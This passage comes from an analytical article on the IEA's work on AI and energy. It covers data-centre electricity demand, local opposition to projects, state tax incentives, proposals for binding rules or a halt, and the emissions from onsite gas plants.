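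The new forum is separate from the Energy and AI Observatory, which the IEA launched in June 2025 and also called a platform. The observatory is a website with data on data centres' electricity use and examples of AI in the energy sector. It is useful, but it does not give utilities and developers a way to agree on forecasts.

A more serious weakness is the absence of consumer groups and local residents, who are challenging electricity rates and blocking projects. The work plan says that dialogue should include civil society as well as governments, regulators and industry, yet both the planned meetings and Birol's platform are described as being for government and industry. A forum without these groups could produce better forecasts but still fail to get many projects built.

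The work plan also promised a special report on AI and energy security in 2026, covering connections, permits, flexibility, supply chains and cybersecurity. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* is probably at least part of it. It is labelled a special report, the subtitle given in its introduction mentions energy security, and it covers most of these topics. But it discusses connection queues mainly in a single box and does not contain the "proven toolkit of solutions" that the plan described. By early November the IEA had also published *Powering Artificial Intelligence*, whose title resembles another of the plan's promises, to describe affordable ways of powering AI. The agency may have divided the planned work between the two reports.

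### Public opposition

In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects with an estimated investment of $98 billion. The IEA takes this count from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. At the IEA's estimate of construction costs, $98 billion would pay for about 2 to 2.5 GW of advanced AI data centres, including the computers.

The count includes delayed projects as well as stopped ones. A developer that loses a zoning vote may build the same data centre in another county, so the count could greatly overstate the lasting effect on electricity demand. The risk to individual companies is still serious, because the average project in the count was worth almost $5 billion.

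Surveys increasingly show that people worry about AI's effects on electricity prices, jobs, the economy and the environment. Energy policy can address some of these concerns, for example through tariffs that protect households from the cost of a substation, but it will not reassure people who expect AI to take their jobs.

Environmental concerns also differ locally and globally. The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the world's electricity emissions. Even if that share seems small, it does not address the concerns of people who live beside gas turbines.

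The IEA argues that public acceptance will depend on showing that AI makes energy more affordable, secure and sustainable, including locally. This seems optimistic. Residents who object to noise or higher bills have little reason to change their minds when a forecasting tool helps a wind farm somewhere else. Lower bills or a quieter site would probably persuade more of them.

### Binding rules, a halt or faster building

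Critics of voluntary cooperation want obligations that companies cannot drop when they become expensive. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists makes this argument about the White House pledge. PJM's market monitor wants data centres to bring new supply, accept being cut off first or wait. Such rules don't depend on goodwill or accurate forecasts, because a data centre without enough power could not demand firm service.

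States may hesitate to impose strict rules on data centres. At least 37 American states offered data centres tax incentives in late 2025, and a state with strict rules could lose projects to one without them. The IEA says the conflict between charging data centres fairly and staying competitive is central to the current debate. This conflict is a good argument for common rules across a region, but also a reason to doubt that states will agree on them voluntarily. Opposition to data centres could make states less hesitant, since the IEA thinks it might also put the tax incentives at risk.

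A complete halt to new data centres would give grid planners time to catch up and keep those centres from adding to a power shortage. Singapore kept one in place for years. But a halt works only if someone builds new capacity in the meantime. Investors in power plants need customers, and if a pause makes future demand look doubtful, they may postpone the plants needed to end the shortage.

Others think the greater danger is moving too slowly. Birol said that countries offering secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity "will be one step ahead". The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, after a decade of losing market share. BloombergNEF argues for speed on environmental grounds, because slow grid connections push developers towards onsite gas. It estimates that the American gas plants announced for data centre sites would emit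 345 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year if companies built and ran them all. The net increase would equal 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions.

Many of those plants will never open, so the actual increase should be much smaller. Faster connections would help the climate only where the grid is cleaner than an onsite gas plant. BloombergNEF warns that in emerging markets that rely on coal, connecting data centres quickly can increase fossil fuel use unless cleaner plants are built alongside them. In PJM, where power plants are already scarce, faster connections would increase demand sooner without adding supply.
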